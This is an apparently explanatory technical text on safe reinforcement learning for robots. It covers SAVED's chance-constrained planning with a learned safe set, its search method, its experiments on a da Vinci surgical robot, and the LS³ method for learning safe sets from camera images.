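### The optimisation problem

At every time step, SAVED looks for the actions u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise

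E[C(x(0)) + C(x(1)) + … + C(x(N−1)) + V(x(N))]

subject to three conditions:

x(i+1) ~ f(x(i), u(i)) for every i from 0 to N−1,

ρ(x(N)) > δ,

P(x(0), …, x(N) all satisfy the user's constraints) ≥ β.

The symbols mean the following:

- x(0) is the robot's current state, x(1) to x(N) are predicted states, and N is the planning horizon.
- C is the task-completion cost, 1 outside the goal and 0 inside it.
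- V is the learned value function, which stands in for everything after the horizon.
- E is the average over the futures that the model considers possible.
- f is the learned dynamics model. The sign ~ means that each next state is a random draw from the model's prediction.
- ρ is a density fitted to the safe set. It is high where there are many stored states and zero far away from them. δ is the threshold it must exceed.
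- P is a probability according to the learned model, and β is the lowest probability of staying within the constraints that the user will accept for one plan.

The first condition only defines how the model generates the predicted states. The other two are SAVED's defining constraints. The β constraint is a chance constraint that excludes plans too likely to hit something before step N. The ρ constraint excludes plans that reach step N without a collision but end in a state from which nobody has finished the task.

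The constraint on the last state also protects the planner from errors in V. The planner minimises predicted cost, and the network might predict far too low a cost in a corner of the workspace where it had no training data. Without the constraint, the agent would head for that corner. The constraint lets the planner use V only near states from successful attempts, where the network was trained on data.

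Forbidden states appear only in the chance constraint. C and V do not include collisions, so the user doesn't have to choose a penalty for them.

### A safe set with some width

A plan is unlikely to end exactly on a stored state when the environment is noisy and the model is imperfect. SAVED therefore accepts a plan if its last state is within distance α of any stored state.

Statisticians call this a kernel density estimate with a top-hat kernel. Each stored state adds a constant amount to the density within distance α and nothing beyond it, so the density at x is proportional to the number of stored states within α of x. Thananjeyan sets δ to zero in all experiments, so one stored state is enough, and the program only has to check whether the nearest one is within α. A state that the robot passed through once by luck counts as much as a state on the path of fifty successful attempts.

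The distance is Euclidean over all coordinates of the state, whatever their units. In the navigation tasks, the state consists of two positions and two velocities. With α = 3, the value in at least two of these tasks, the planner accepts a state at the same position as a stored one even if its velocity differs by up to 3 units, and the agent may not be able to brake in time from there. If a stored state is right next to a thin wall, its ball also extends through to the other side. The user's constraint test rules out states inside the wall but not those behind it, from which the goal may be unreachable.

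SAVED also removes the oldest states from the set. LMPC never needs to do this, because it can always repeat the action recorded at a stored state. SAVED has to plan from that state with its current networks, which change after every attempt. After fifty attempts spent refining a short route, a robot may no longer be able to complete the demonstrator's longer one. If the old states stayed in the set, the planner would still assume the agent could finish the task from them. The designer chooses how much history to keep for each task.

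### Searching for a sequence of actions

The optimisation problem has no neat formula for its solution, so SAVED searches by trial and error inside the model. It uses the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Start with a normal distribution for each action in the sequence, cut off at the limits of what the robot can do.
2. Draw a large number of action sequences from these distributions.
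3. Simulate each sequence several times with the dynamics model. Discard the sequences that fail either constraint and give each of the others its average cost.
4. Take the sequences with the lowest costs, called the elites, and fit new normal distributions to them.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds. Then execute the first action of the result and start again from the new state.

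The distributions usually become narrower with each round and move towards better actions. In ABC-LMPC, the search at each time step also starts from the previous step's solution, which saves some computation.

The simplest alternative to the cross-entropy method is to draw all the sequences at once and use the best. Chua and colleagues compared the two methods on the simulated runner, with 2,500 sequences for each. They used the simulator itself as the dynamics model, so that only the search differed. The cross-entropy method got a much higher reward. This is unsurprising, since a 15-step plan for six motors has 90 numbers, and a random draw rarely gets most of them right together.

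SAVED adds the filter in step 3. It discards a sequence if more than a fraction 1 − β of its rollouts break a constraint. It also discards a sequence if even one of its rollouts ends outside the safe set. Thananjeyan and colleagues do not report the number of rollouts per sequence, but with the 20 that PETS uses, β = 0.8 allows up to four collisions and β = 0.9 allows two. The filter would treat four invented plans like this:

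| Plan | Average cost | Rollouts that collide | Rollouts that end outside the safe set | β = 0.8 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | passes | fails |
| B | 41 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | fails | fails |
| C | 48 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | passes | passes |
| D | 38 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | fails | fails |

Plan D takes the fewest steps, but it is too dangerous at either value of β. Plan B never collides, but it fails because of a single rollout. At β = 0.8, plans A and C remain, and A takes fewer steps. At β = 0.9, only plan C remains, so the robot takes four more steps in exchange for a lower risk.

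The filter is stricter about the safe set than about collisions because the simulation covers only the planning horizon. The filter can count collisions that occur within the horizon. If a rollout ends outside the safe set, whatever might go wrong afterwards is beyond the horizon, and the planner has no estimate of how likely it is.

Twenty rollouts give only a rough estimate of a probability. If a plan's true collision risk under the model is 15%, it should fail at β = 0.9, but about 40% of the time no more than two of its 20 rollouts will collide and it will pass. The search makes this worse because it examines many risky plans, and those with lucky rollouts pass. If cutting close to an obstacle also saves steps, these plans are likely to be among the elites. With 20 rollouts, any β above 0.95 has the same effect as β = 1, because a single collision is already 5%. Even then, a plan with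 a true risk of 5% passes 36% of the time.

The published pseudocode doesn't cover the case where the filter discards every sequence. ABC-LMPC avoids this by adding large penalties to sequences instead of discarding them, so it can always choose the least bad one, although that one may break a constraint.

### What changes after an attempt

During an attempt, SAVED adds each transition (the state, action, cost and next state) to the replay buffer. When the attempt ends, whatever the outcome, it retrains the dynamics and value networks on the buffer. It adds the attempt's states to the safe set only if the last state is in the goal.

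Suppose the robot clips an obstacle at step 20. The episode ends and the safe set does not grow, but the dynamics networks gain 20 more transitions, including the ones just before the collision. If the robot hit the obstacle because it slid further than predicted, the next predictions will include more sliding. More of the rollouts that pass close to the obstacle will collide in simulation, and the filter will reject plans it would have accepted before. The value networks do not learn that the obstacle is dangerous, because the last step had a cost of 1, like any other step outside the goal.

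If the robot runs out of time, the update is the same but includes more transitions. An attempt also counts as a failure if the robot reaches the goal and then drifts out before the time limit. This rule is sensible because the robot has not shown that it can reach the goal from those states and stay there. But it can exclude a good route because of trouble in the last few steps.

### Leaving the safe set and coming back faster

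The safe set constraint applies only to the last state of a plan, so earlier states can be anywhere the user's constraints allow. The agent can leave the safe set as long as the model predicts that it can return within N steps.

Suppose the demonstrator took 60 steps in a wide arc around an obstacle. At step 10, the planner finds that the agent can cut across the bend in 15 steps and rejoin the arc where the demonstrator was at step 35. From there, 25 steps remain, so the whole attempt would take 10 + 15 + 25 = 50 steps.

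The agent then executes the first action and plans again. It is now one step off the arc, and its next plan may rejoin the arc at a later point, or sooner if the shortcut is harder than expected. The agent can stay outside the safe set for much longer than N steps because each new plan moves the point of return further ahead. If it reaches the goal, all the new states join the safe set. The next attempt can then end its plans on the shortcut and leave the shortcut for a better one.

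The radius α gives the agent a second way to improve. In LMPC, a plan has to end on a recorded state, so the robot in the grid example could get stuck repeating the demonstration. In SAVED, the plan can end within a distance α of the old path, on the inside of the bend. If the attempt succeeds, its path joins the set, and the next attempt can move a little further in. The drawback is that the agent has never completed the task from that exact end point, only from one nearby.

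SAVED has no bonus for exploring new places, so the agent leaves its old path only when the model predicts a lower cost. If part of a better route is more than N steps from the safe set, the agent cannot take that route until the set has grown towards it.

### A limit on each plan does not limit the whole attempt

A user who sets β = 0.9 might expect at most one attempt in ten to end in a collision. But β applies to a single plan, and the agent makes a new plan at every step. Small risks add up quickly. If every step carried an independent 1% risk of a violation, the risk over 50 steps would be

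1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Moreover, β does not determine the risk per step. Take β = 0.9 and a horizon of 15. Every plan may then have a 10% risk, but the effect depends on where in the plan that risk lies. Three cases show how much the outcome can vary over 50 steps:

- If the risk is spread evenly over the plan, it is 0.7% per step and about 30% for the attempt.
- If each plan has its full 10% risk in the first action, which is the one the robot executes, a collision is almost certain, at 99.5%.
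- If the risk is always near the end of the plan, the agent may have time to steer away before it gets there, and it may never collide at all.

The third case is probably closer to what happens in open space, because a planner that replans repeatedly has many chances to avoid an obstacle. The second case could arise in a narrow gap, where the danger is immediate and there is no other route.

Keeping the risk of every executed step below 0.1% would be enough to keep the risk of a 50-step attempt below 5%, because the total risk can't exceed the sum of the steps' risks. Simulation is a slow way to check a risk this small, since even 3,000 rollouts without a collision only support an upper limit of about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the model, so if all five networks predict too much grip, more rollouts will not correct the error.

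### Which guarantees are gone

SAVED keeps LMPC's assumption of a fixed goal but lets the start vary slightly. It doesn't assume known dynamics, an exact record of remaining costs, or an exact test of whether a state is in the safe set. Its search also has no fallback plan when it finds nothing good.

The proof that a valid plan always exists relied on reusing the old plan and adding one recorded action. In SAVED, the robot may not arrive where the model predicted, so the rest of the old plan may miss the safe set. Even if the plan ends inside a ball, the recorded action was taken from the state at the ball's centre, and the same action may lead outside the safe set when taken from a point near the edge.

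The proof for ABC-LMPC needs a safe set that the machine can stay inside under every possible disturbance. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that a set built from sampled trajectories doesn't have this property, although it comes closer with more trajectories. SAVED adds at most one trajectory per iteration and discards old states, so a valid plan at one step does not guarantee a valid plan at the next.

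LMPC's proof that cost never rises from one attempt to the next also fails for SAVED. In LMPC, the machine can achieve a state's recorded cost again by repeating what it did, but SAVED's V is an estimate and may be too low. If V is 20 for a state that is 40 steps from the goal, the planner may give up a route with 30 steps left for a longer one through that state. The next round of temporal-difference updates may correct the estimate, but only after the attempt has had a higher cost than the one before.

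SAVED therefore cannot guarantee that it will find a valid plan at every step, keep violations below any particular rate, reach the goal, or do at least as well on later attempts as on earlier ones. Thananjeyan writes only that the robot "approximately maintains the ability to return to the safe set", and limits the theoretical guarantees to known dynamics. Users have to rely on experiments to find out how often SAVED fails.

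### States with few dimensions

The tasks Thananjeyan and colleagues chose all have fewer than 17 state coordinates, partly because of the top-hat density. Suppose a new state differs from a stored one by 0.1 in every coordinate. The distance between them is 0.2 with four coordinates and 0.4 with 16. For a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 coordinates, it is about 11. A designer would have to make α large enough to allow for such harmless differences, but the ball would then also contain images in which a few pixels have changed completely, and those pixels might show the needle. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore describe the density as reasonable for low-dimensional states and suggest other ways of estimating it for larger ones.

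The robot also needs to measure its state. Joint sensors are enough for an arm moving through free space. For a task with thread or cloth, someone has to either find a few numbers that describe the situation well enough to predict what happens next, or arrange the task so that the gripper's position is enough.

### Planning takes time

SAVED runs its whole search at every time step because it has no policy network that turns a state directly into an action. If the search uses five rounds of 500 sequences, as in the comparison by Chua and colleagues, with 20 rollouts per sequence and 15 steps per rollout, choosing one action takes 750,000 predictions. Chua and colleagues regard control rates below 20 decisions per second as undesirable for robots. At 20 decisions per second, the computer would have to make 15 million predictions per second, in addition to checking constraints and looking up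 distances to stored states.

A graphics processor can simulate all the rollouts of a round in parallel, but each step of a rollout depends on the previous step, and each round depends on the elites of the previous round, so 75 stages must run in sequence. Lowering β does not save time, because the planner has to simulate a sequence before rejecting it. Using fewer rollouts would save time, but it would make the estimate of the collision risk even rougher.

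One remedy would be to train a policy network to choose good actions directly, instead of having the robot search for them. Chua and colleagues tried this for PETS, adjusting a policy with gradients calculated through the dynamics model, but it did not work well. A policy network would also have no built-in check on where its actions lead, so SAVED would need another way to enforce its two constraints.

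### When there are two good options

The cross-entropy method models each action with a single normal distribution. This has only one peak, so it fits poorly when there are two distinct good options. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead and the robot can pass it equally well by steering left (−1) or right (+1). About half the elites will be near −1 and half near +1, so the new distribution will have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The search has hardly narrowed and is now centred on steering straight at the obstacle.

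Chance usually breaks the tie. If 60% of the elites in one round go right, the mean shifts to 0.2, the next round draws more sequences on that side, and the search may settle there after a few rounds. But the fixed number of rounds may run out first. A controller that then executes the mean of the elites will drive straight ahead, even though every elite avoided the obstacle. Executing the best single sequence that passed the filter is safer, since the planner has at least simulated that one.

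The tie can also return at the next time step, when the robot is closer to the obstacle. Starting each search from the previous solution helps, because once the robot has begun to turn right, most new candidates will also turn right. This becomes a disadvantage if the right side turns out to be blocked, since few candidates will then go left.

The dynamics networks have the same weakness, because each also outputs a normal distribution. Chua and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as the distribution of outcomes has a single peak. But a block balanced on an edge may fall to either side, and a single normal distribution fitted to both outcomes is centred between them, where the block never comes to rest.

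## What SAVED achieved in simulation and on a surgical robot

SAVED has no guarantees, so the evidence for it is experimental. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks and on two tasks with a real surgical robot. It learned far faster than the other reinforcement-learning methods that had only a task-completion cost, and after about an hour of training on the robot, it tied 20 knots in 20 attempts. However, at least one other method eventually did better on four of the six simulated tasks, and the robot occasionally violated its constraints while learning.

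### How the comparison worked

Each method received the same demonstrations and had three training runs per task. The runs differed only in random factors, such as the networks' initial weights and noise in the environment, so the spread between them shows how much chance affects the results. A success again meant reaching the goal and staying there until time ran out.

| Method | What it learns from besides the demonstrations | How it uses the demonstrations | How it handles constraints |
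|---|---|---|---|
| SAVED | Task-completion cost | Dynamics model, value function, safe set | Rejects risky plans |
| SAVED without the safe set | Task-completion cost | Dynamics model, value function | Rejects risky plans |
| PETSfD | Task-completion cost | Dynamics model | Rejects risky plans |
| PETSfD Dense | Hand-tuned dense cost | Dynamics model | Rejects risky plans |
| SACfD | Task-completion cost | First round of training data | Penalty for violations |
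| OEFD | Task-completion cost | Behaviour cloning alongside reinforcement learning | Penalty for violations |
| Clone | Nothing | Behaviour cloning | None |

"fD" stands for "from demonstrations". SACfD is soft actor-critic, which learns a policy without a dynamics model. OEFD, which Ashvin Nair and colleagues developed, is also model-free and builds on an older algorithm, DDPG. PETSfD is the comparison version of PETS mentioned earlier and has no value function.

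The planners could apply the user's constraint test to predicted states and reject plans that would cause a collision, whereas the model-free methods, SACfD and OEFD, had to hit an obstacle to learn that it was forbidden. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that on two of the navigation tasks, every method they tracked during training clearly exceeded its limit on violations, because the agent first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe. Part of SAVED's advantage in safety over the model-free methods therefore comes from the constraint test. PETSfD is a fairer comparison because it is also a planner and could use the same test.

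In the cost curves, any attempt that violated a constraint received the maximum cost, as if the agent had never reached the goal. This prevents an early crash from looking cheap, but it also makes the average ambiguous. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that finishes in 40 steps nine times out of ten and collides the tenth time has an average cost of

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46,

the same as an agent that always takes 46 steps and never collides. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore also reported how often each method succeeded and how often it respected the constraints. The constraint rate isn't enough by itself either, since an agent that never moves scores 100%.

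### Four navigation tasks

In the navigation tasks, a point mass had to reach a small disc around the origin using horizontal and vertical forces. In the first task, it had to travel a long way through open space. In the second, a large obstacle blocked the direct route. In the third, a large obstacle had a channel through it, close to the straight line to the goal. In the fourth, an obstacle surrounded the goal except for a narrow entrance.

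The tasks had linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, which a neural network can learn from little data. They therefore tested whether SAVED could plan over long distances and around obstacles, but were not a hard test of its dynamics model.

SAVED violated no constraints in any of the four tasks, and it succeeded more often than every other reinforcement-learning method that used the task-completion cost. PETSfD, SACfD and OEFD never completed a task in the first 100 iterations. They mostly satisfied the constraints, which is easy for an agent that makes little progress.

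PETSfD failed even though it had the same kind of dynamics model as SAVED and a horizon long enough to reach the goal. Its search had to find a complete route by sampling, with no value function to favour plans that ended a little closer to the goal.

Cloning sometimes succeeded more often than SAVED but was no faster than the demonstrator. A user who only wants the task done, even at the demonstrator's pace, may have little reason to use a more complicated method.

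### 100 iterations against 10,000

The model-free methods usually need far more experience than a planner, so Thananjeyan and colleagues also trained them for 10,000 iterations. SAVED still succeeded and satisfied constraints more often over its first 100 iterations than the model-free methods did over all 10,000.

These rates are averages over all of training. A model-free agent that failed 6,000 times, then learned the task and succeeded in its remaining 4,000 attempts would have a success rate of 40%. An agent that failed ten times and then succeeded 90 times would have a rate of 90%, though both were succeeding every time by the end. The comparison shows that SAVED failed less often while learning, which matters on a robot, but it doesn't show which method was better at the end of training.

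Tomilin and colleagues measured both how quickly their methods learned and how well they finished, and the rankings differed. The method with the highest average learning efficiency also violated the constraints most during training on seven of the eight tasks. In one task, three of the four methods they tracked exceeded the limit during training, though all four were within it at the end.

The difference in the number of attempts matters on a real robot, where SAVED's 50 iterations of knot-tying took about an hour. At that pace, 100 iterations would take about two hours and 10,000 would take more than eight days without a break.

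### Where a dense cost worked better

On the first and third navigation tasks, PETSfD Dense found better paths than SAVED. PETSfD Dense used the straight-line distance to the goal as its cost, which guides the agent well in these two tasks. The first task takes place in open space, so the agent should head straight for the goal. In the third, the channel lies near the straight line to the goal, so reducing the distance leads the agent towards the channel.

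On the second and fourth tasks, where the agent has to take a detour and distance is a misleading guide, SAVED learned faster.

SAVED's result on the third task may also reflect the limits of its exploration. If the demonstrations took a wide route, SAVED's plans may have been too short to reach the channel, as with the shortcut in the earlier grid example. The distance cost does not depend on the demonstrated route.

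So a designer who knows a good dense cost should probably use it. SAVED is more useful when the obvious cost is misleading, which a designer may not know in advance.

### Reaching, and moving a block

The other two simulated tasks used robot arms and had no forbidden states. In the reaching task, a PR2 robot had to move its hand to a small target using an arm with seven joints. In the pick-and-place task, a Fetch robot had to pick up a block from a fixed position and carry it to a target.

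Thananjeyan and colleagues automated the opening and closing of the Fetch robot's gripper. SAVED's single-peaked search handles choices like the one between open and closed badly. The agent therefore only had to learn where to move, and the result provides little evidence about whether SAVED could learn to grasp.

SAVED learned faster than the other methods on both tasks, but the model-free methods outperformed it with longer training. This is plausible because a policy network can keep improving over thousands of attempts, while SAVED has to find each action with a short search and keep its plans close to past successes.

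The final result matters more than the number of attempts if the designer has a fast and accurate simulator. Tomilin and colleagues needed 13 minutes on one graphics processor to train a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target, and the arm took 500 million steps in that time. Reducing the number of attempts has almost no value there, but it matters when no simulator is good enough, as may be the case for a surgical robot pulling thread.

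The safe set gave no improvement on the reaching task. An arm in free space can reach the target from almost anywhere, so requiring plans to end in familiar states mostly excludes harmless plans. On pick-and-place, the safe set made training noticeably more stable. An arm that knocks the block away or loses its grip may be unable to finish the task, and plans that end near earlier successes are less likely to cause these failures.

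### The Figure-8 and the shortcut

The real robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical system with remotely controlled arms. Cables move its joints, which makes its movements imprecise. In the first task, one arm had to trace a figure-8 in the air while staying within 1 cm of a reference path.

The agent found a shortcut on the figure-8 path. Where the path crosses itself, the agent turned directly onto the last part instead of going round the second loop. It stayed inside the tube and reached the goal quickly, so this was an excellent solution as the task was defined.

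Suppose the state records only the gripper's position, and a demonstration takes 60 steps and passes the crossing at step 15 and again at step 45. The safe set then contains the same position twice, once with 45 steps to go and once with 15. An agent that reaches the crossing for the first time can plan to end at a stored state just beyond it on the last part of the path. The value function can't account for the skipped loop, because the state doesn't record which parts of the path the agent has covered.

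Thananjeyan and colleagues split the figure into two segments that do not cross themselves, trained SAVED on each separately, and ran the two controllers in sequence. The transition went smoothly, but the user had to notice the shortcut and divide the task by hand. The same problem could arise in any task where the robot must visit places in a particular order, unless the state includes a record of what the robot has already done.

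After the split, SAVED succeeded in most attempts, while the comparison methods left the tube on nearly every attempt. PETSfD applied the same constraint test as SAVED but needed longer plans. If each step of a randomly chosen plan had a 90% chance of staying in the tube, a 10-step plan would stay inside 35% of the time and a 30-step plan only 4% of the time. A planner with a long horizon may therefore find hardly any acceptable plans.

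### Tying a surgical knot

In the knot-tying task, one arm wraps a thread around the other arm, which then grasps the far end of the thread and pulls the knot tight. SAVED learned only the part of the first arm's motion that forms the loop, and it again had to keep the arm within 1 cm of a reference path. A hand-written program controlled the second arm. The user had therefore already worked out how to tie the knot, and SAVED had to learn to make the loop faster and more smoothly.

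The demonstrations took an average of 34 steps. Over 50 iterations of training, SAVED succeeded in more than 75% of its attempts, while the comparison methods succeeded in less than 5%. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that after 15 iterations SAVED completed the task fairly consistently, with only a few failures. At the average pace of 50 iterations an hour, 15 iterations take about 18 minutes.

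In a test after training, the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials. It took 21.9 steps on average, 36% fewer than the demonstrations, and never more than 25. A controller with a true success rate of 75% would succeed 20 times in a row only about 0.3% of the time, so the trained controller was almost certainly more reliable than it had been on average during training. But its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

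The training figure is also consistent with up to 12 failures in 50 attempts. Some of these were constraint violations, which Thananjeyan and colleagues describe as occasional. Leaving a 1 cm tube ends the attempt but is not necessarily a collision, so the robot had some room for mistakes. In a real operation, the acceptable margin would depend on what lay just outside the tube.

The violations were partly due to the settings. Thananjeyan and colleagues used β = 0.8 on the robot and found that some risk was useful because the tube was so narrow. With a stricter β, the planner might have rejected nearly everything.

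PETSfD rarely left the tube but almost never finished the task. SAVED without the safe set almost always left the tube and never finished the task, even though it kept the value function and the chance constraint.

### Removing the safe set

The version without the safe set could complete the navigation tasks, but much less often than full SAVED, especially when there were obstacles. This is the best evidence that the constraint on the last state helps, since nothing else about the algorithm changed.

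Without the safe set, the planner can choose plans that end with the agent moving too fast next to an obstacle, or in a region where the value function is far too low. Neither is much of a danger on the reaching task, which may be why the safe set made no difference there.

### How wide the safe set should be

On the second navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues varied α, the distance within which a state counts as close enough to a stored one. SAVED was fairly sensitive to this value.

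When α was too small, the agent hardly explored. It could not find acceptable plans that ended further along the route, so it made little progress and collected little data near the goal for its dynamics model. When α was too large, the agent at first visited states from which it could not reliably finish, and early training became unstable.

SAVED is sensitive to α partly because its filter rejects a plan if even one simulated rollout ends outside the safe set. Suppose SAVED simulates 20 rollouts and each has a 99% chance of ending inside. The plan then passes 82% of the time. If a slightly smaller α lowers the chance per rollout to 90%, the plan passes only 12% of the time.

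This is inconvenient because the right α depends on the noise and on the units of the state. Finding it by trial and error takes training runs, and on a real robot, runs with too large an α may cause damage.

### Accepting more risk

Lowering β on the same task led to many more collisions. At β = 0, which turns the chance constraint off, most attempts ended in a collision or failed in some other way. Without the constraint, the planner can take a route through an obstacle as long as the route ends in the safe set.

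The safe set therefore cannot replace the chance constraint. The experiments without the safe set show that checking for collisions along the way is not enough either.

### The penalty for the model-free methods

SACfD and OEFD had no such filter, so their behaviour depended on the penalty for a violation. They learned to avoid obstacles when the penalty was high, but took much longer to learn the task; when it was low, they took more risks and completed the task more often. This is the trade-off from the earlier break-even calculation.

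The constraint rates for these two methods therefore depend on the penalty as well as the algorithm. A different penalty would have made them look safer and less capable, or the reverse.

The scale of the reward can also affect learning directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that multiplied all the rewards in a simulated running task by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. DDPG, the algorithm underlying OEFD, failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01, though the effect varied between tasks and settings. A large collision penalty changes the range of values the network must predict, so it may interfere with learning even if it gives the agent the right incentives.

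### What three runs can show

With three runs per method, the clearest possible ordering puts every run of the first method ahead of every run of the second. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by luck 5% of the time, because it is one of 20 equally likely ways to split the six ranked results into two groups of three.

The error bars on SAVED's cost curves show one standard deviation across the runs. If the results are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. Two methods may therefore be equally good even if their error bars do not overlap.

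Reinforcement-learning results vary enough between runs for this to matter. Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.0016), although only the random numbers had changed.

To measure how uncertainty shrinks with more runs, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods 20 times on each of eight tasks. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extended on average 40% above and below the mean score, and they could not tell which method was best. With five runs, it extended 22%. On two tasks, the interval was wider after 20 runs than after three because the first three happened to give similar scores, so close agreement between runs doesn't prove that a method is reliable.

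Both studies used model-free methods that learned without demonstrations. SAVED's results may vary less because good demonstrations give every run a similar start, but three runs are too few to confirm this.

Much of SAVED's advantage is probably not due to luck. SAVED completed all four navigation tasks, while PETSfD, SACfD and OEFD completed none of them in 100 iterations. On the robot, the figures were more than 75% for SAVED against less than 5%. The smaller differences, some of which count against SAVED, are much less certain. For example, three runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the safe set on the reaching task.

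Each run kept the same goal and nearly the same start, so more runs would not make the tasks more varied. The 20 knots measure how well a trained controller repeats one motion under one set of conditions, not how well it would work with a different thread or a new position.

### What the 2019 comparison left out

PETS and soft actor-critic both appeared in 2018 and were strong algorithms in 2019, so the comparison was reasonable at the time. A baseline's performance also depends on how carefully researchers tune it. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues, replacing a small policy network with a larger one cut the score of proximal policy optimisation on a one-legged hopping task from 2,790 to 61. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the baselines demonstrations, tuned the dense cost and tried several penalties, so poor settings are less likely to account for the whole gap.

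The comparison did not include a model-free method designed for constraints, such as one that adjusts its penalty automatically during training. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven ways of handling a safety cost and found that none was best on every task. The seven included two with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier and one that adds the remaining safety budget to the state.

It is hard to say how SAVED would compare with these methods, which trained for 500 million steps without demonstrations, mostly on tasks that rewarded partial progress. Even at 100 steps per attempt, SAVED's 100 iterations come to 10,000 steps. The newer methods would probably learn very little from so few steps, but demonstrations might change that. With a fast simulator and no limit on training, they could well overtake SAVED, as the older model-free methods did on reaching and pick-and-place.

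## Learning the safe set from camera images

SAVED accepts a plan if its last state is close to a stored one, which works for joint angles but not for camera images. LS³ (Latent Space Safe Sets) also requires plans to end in a state from which the agent can finish the task, but it compresses each image to 32 numbers and trains a neural network to recognise such states. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also use compressed images, but define a state as safe if the robot can still avoid failure from it.

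### Distances between images

Suppose an image has 64 by 64 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1, and shows a black dot of four by four pixels on a white background. If the dot moves four pixels sideways, 16 pixels turn white and 16 turn black, each in three colour channels. The Euclidean distance between the two images is then √96, or about 9.8, and it is the same if the dot moves forty pixels. Dimming the light by 9% without moving the dot changes the image by about 10. So any radius α large enough to include the dimmed image also includes an image with the dot on the wrong side of the table.

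The comparison would also be slow. In most of its tasks, LS³'s planner simulates 100,000 final states per action (five rounds of 1,000 sequences with 20 rollouts each). Fifty demonstrations of 100 steps contain 5,000 images, so finding the nearest image to each state could take 500 million comparisons per action, and every success would add more images to search. A classifier needs only one calculation per state, however many images it was trained on.

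### From an image to 32 numbers

LS³ compresses images with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over vectors of 32 numbers, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from a sample. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. The training loss is the squared error over all pixels plus a small penalty that keeps the distribution close to a standard normal. Wilcox and colleagues train the encoder on data recorded before the first attempt and leave it unchanged afterwards.

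The loss weights all pixels equally. The dot above covers 0.4% of the image, so an encoder that ignored it would still score fairly well. A single image also doesn't show speed, so the encoder receives several consecutive frames for a task with a swinging arm.

The rest of LS³ works on latent states. Its dynamics model is an ensemble like SAVED's, except that LS³ chooses a network again at every step of a simulated rollout. As explained earlier, this can hide a persistent error, but LS³'s plans are only 3 to 5 steps long, so errors have few steps to add up. LS³ trains its value function in the same two stages as SAVED.

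LS³ can't apply the user's tests for the goal and for violations directly to predicted states, as SAVED could, because a predicted latent state may not correspond to any real image. Instead, it trains one classifier to recognise the goal and another to estimate the probability of a violation. Training the second classifier requires recorded examples of violations.

### A classifier for the safe set

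The simplest way to train a safe-set classifier is to label each state 1 if its attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Nearly every attempt passes through the states near the start, so if half of the attempts fail, the classifier will learn a value of about 0.5 there, even though the robot has often succeeded from those states.

LS³ uses a recursive target instead. For a state s(t) followed by s(t+1), the classifier f learns to predict

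max(1 if s(t) belongs to a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, γ · f(s(t+1))),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a failed attempt went through states A, B, C and D in that order, and many successful attempts also went through D, so that f(D) is about 1. The targets for the first three states are then:

| State | Simple label | Recursive target, γ = 0.9 | Recursive target, γ = 0.3 |
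|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| B | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8, B and C count as safe, while A falls just below the threshold. This is reasonable because the robot has already moved from C to D, so it can probably do so again and then finish the task from D.

The recursion also fixes most of the problem near the start. If half of the visits to a region come from successful attempts and f is about the same at neighbouring states, then with γ = 0.9, f = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × f, which gives 0.91 instead of 0.5. With γ = 0.3, f is only 0.59. Wilcox and colleagues used 0.9 for their two hardest tasks and 0.3 for the other two.

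One drawback of a classifier is that it outputs a number even for places the robot has never been, where SAVED's density is zero. When Wilcox and colleagues set the threshold too high, performance suffered because the planner exploited local peaks in the classifier's estimate.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method, as in SAVED. If no candidate plan ends in the safe set, it multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and restarts the search, so 0.8 becomes 0.64, then 0.51. This handles a case that SAVED's pseudocode leaves unspecified, but LS³ therefore relaxes the safe-set constraint exactly when the agent is in unfamiliar states.

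### Three simulated tasks

Wilcox and colleagues trained each method ten times per task. In the first task, a point mass had to get around a large obstacle. In the second, a two-joint arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone. In the third, a robot had to push three blocks forward one after another without pushing any off the table. LS³ received 50 successful demonstrations and 50 trajectories with violations for each of the first two tasks, plus 100 short random trajectories for the arm. For the block-pushing task, it received 500 demonstrations and 300 random or violating trajectories.

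On navigation, LS³ succeeded in 98.8% of its training attempts and violated the constraint in 0.5%. Without the safe set, the figures were 81.8% and 1.9%. The results for the other two tasks, again averaged over training, were as follows:

| Method | Reaching: success | Reaching: violations | Pushing: success | Pushing: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS³ | 87.0% | 10.2% | 64.8% | 10.7% |
| LS³ without the safe set | 73.6% | 24.7% | 36.6% | 12.2% |
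| SACfD | 50.2% | 14.6% | 42.5% | 3.3% |
| SACfD with a recovery policy | 47.3% | 14.2% | 46.6% | 5.4% |
| AWAC | 25.5% | 39.8% | 0.6% | 13.8% |

SACfD is the same kind of baseline as in the SAVED experiments. The version with a recovery policy uses Recovery RL, which is described in the next section. AWAC learns from the recorded data, then continues learning on the robot.

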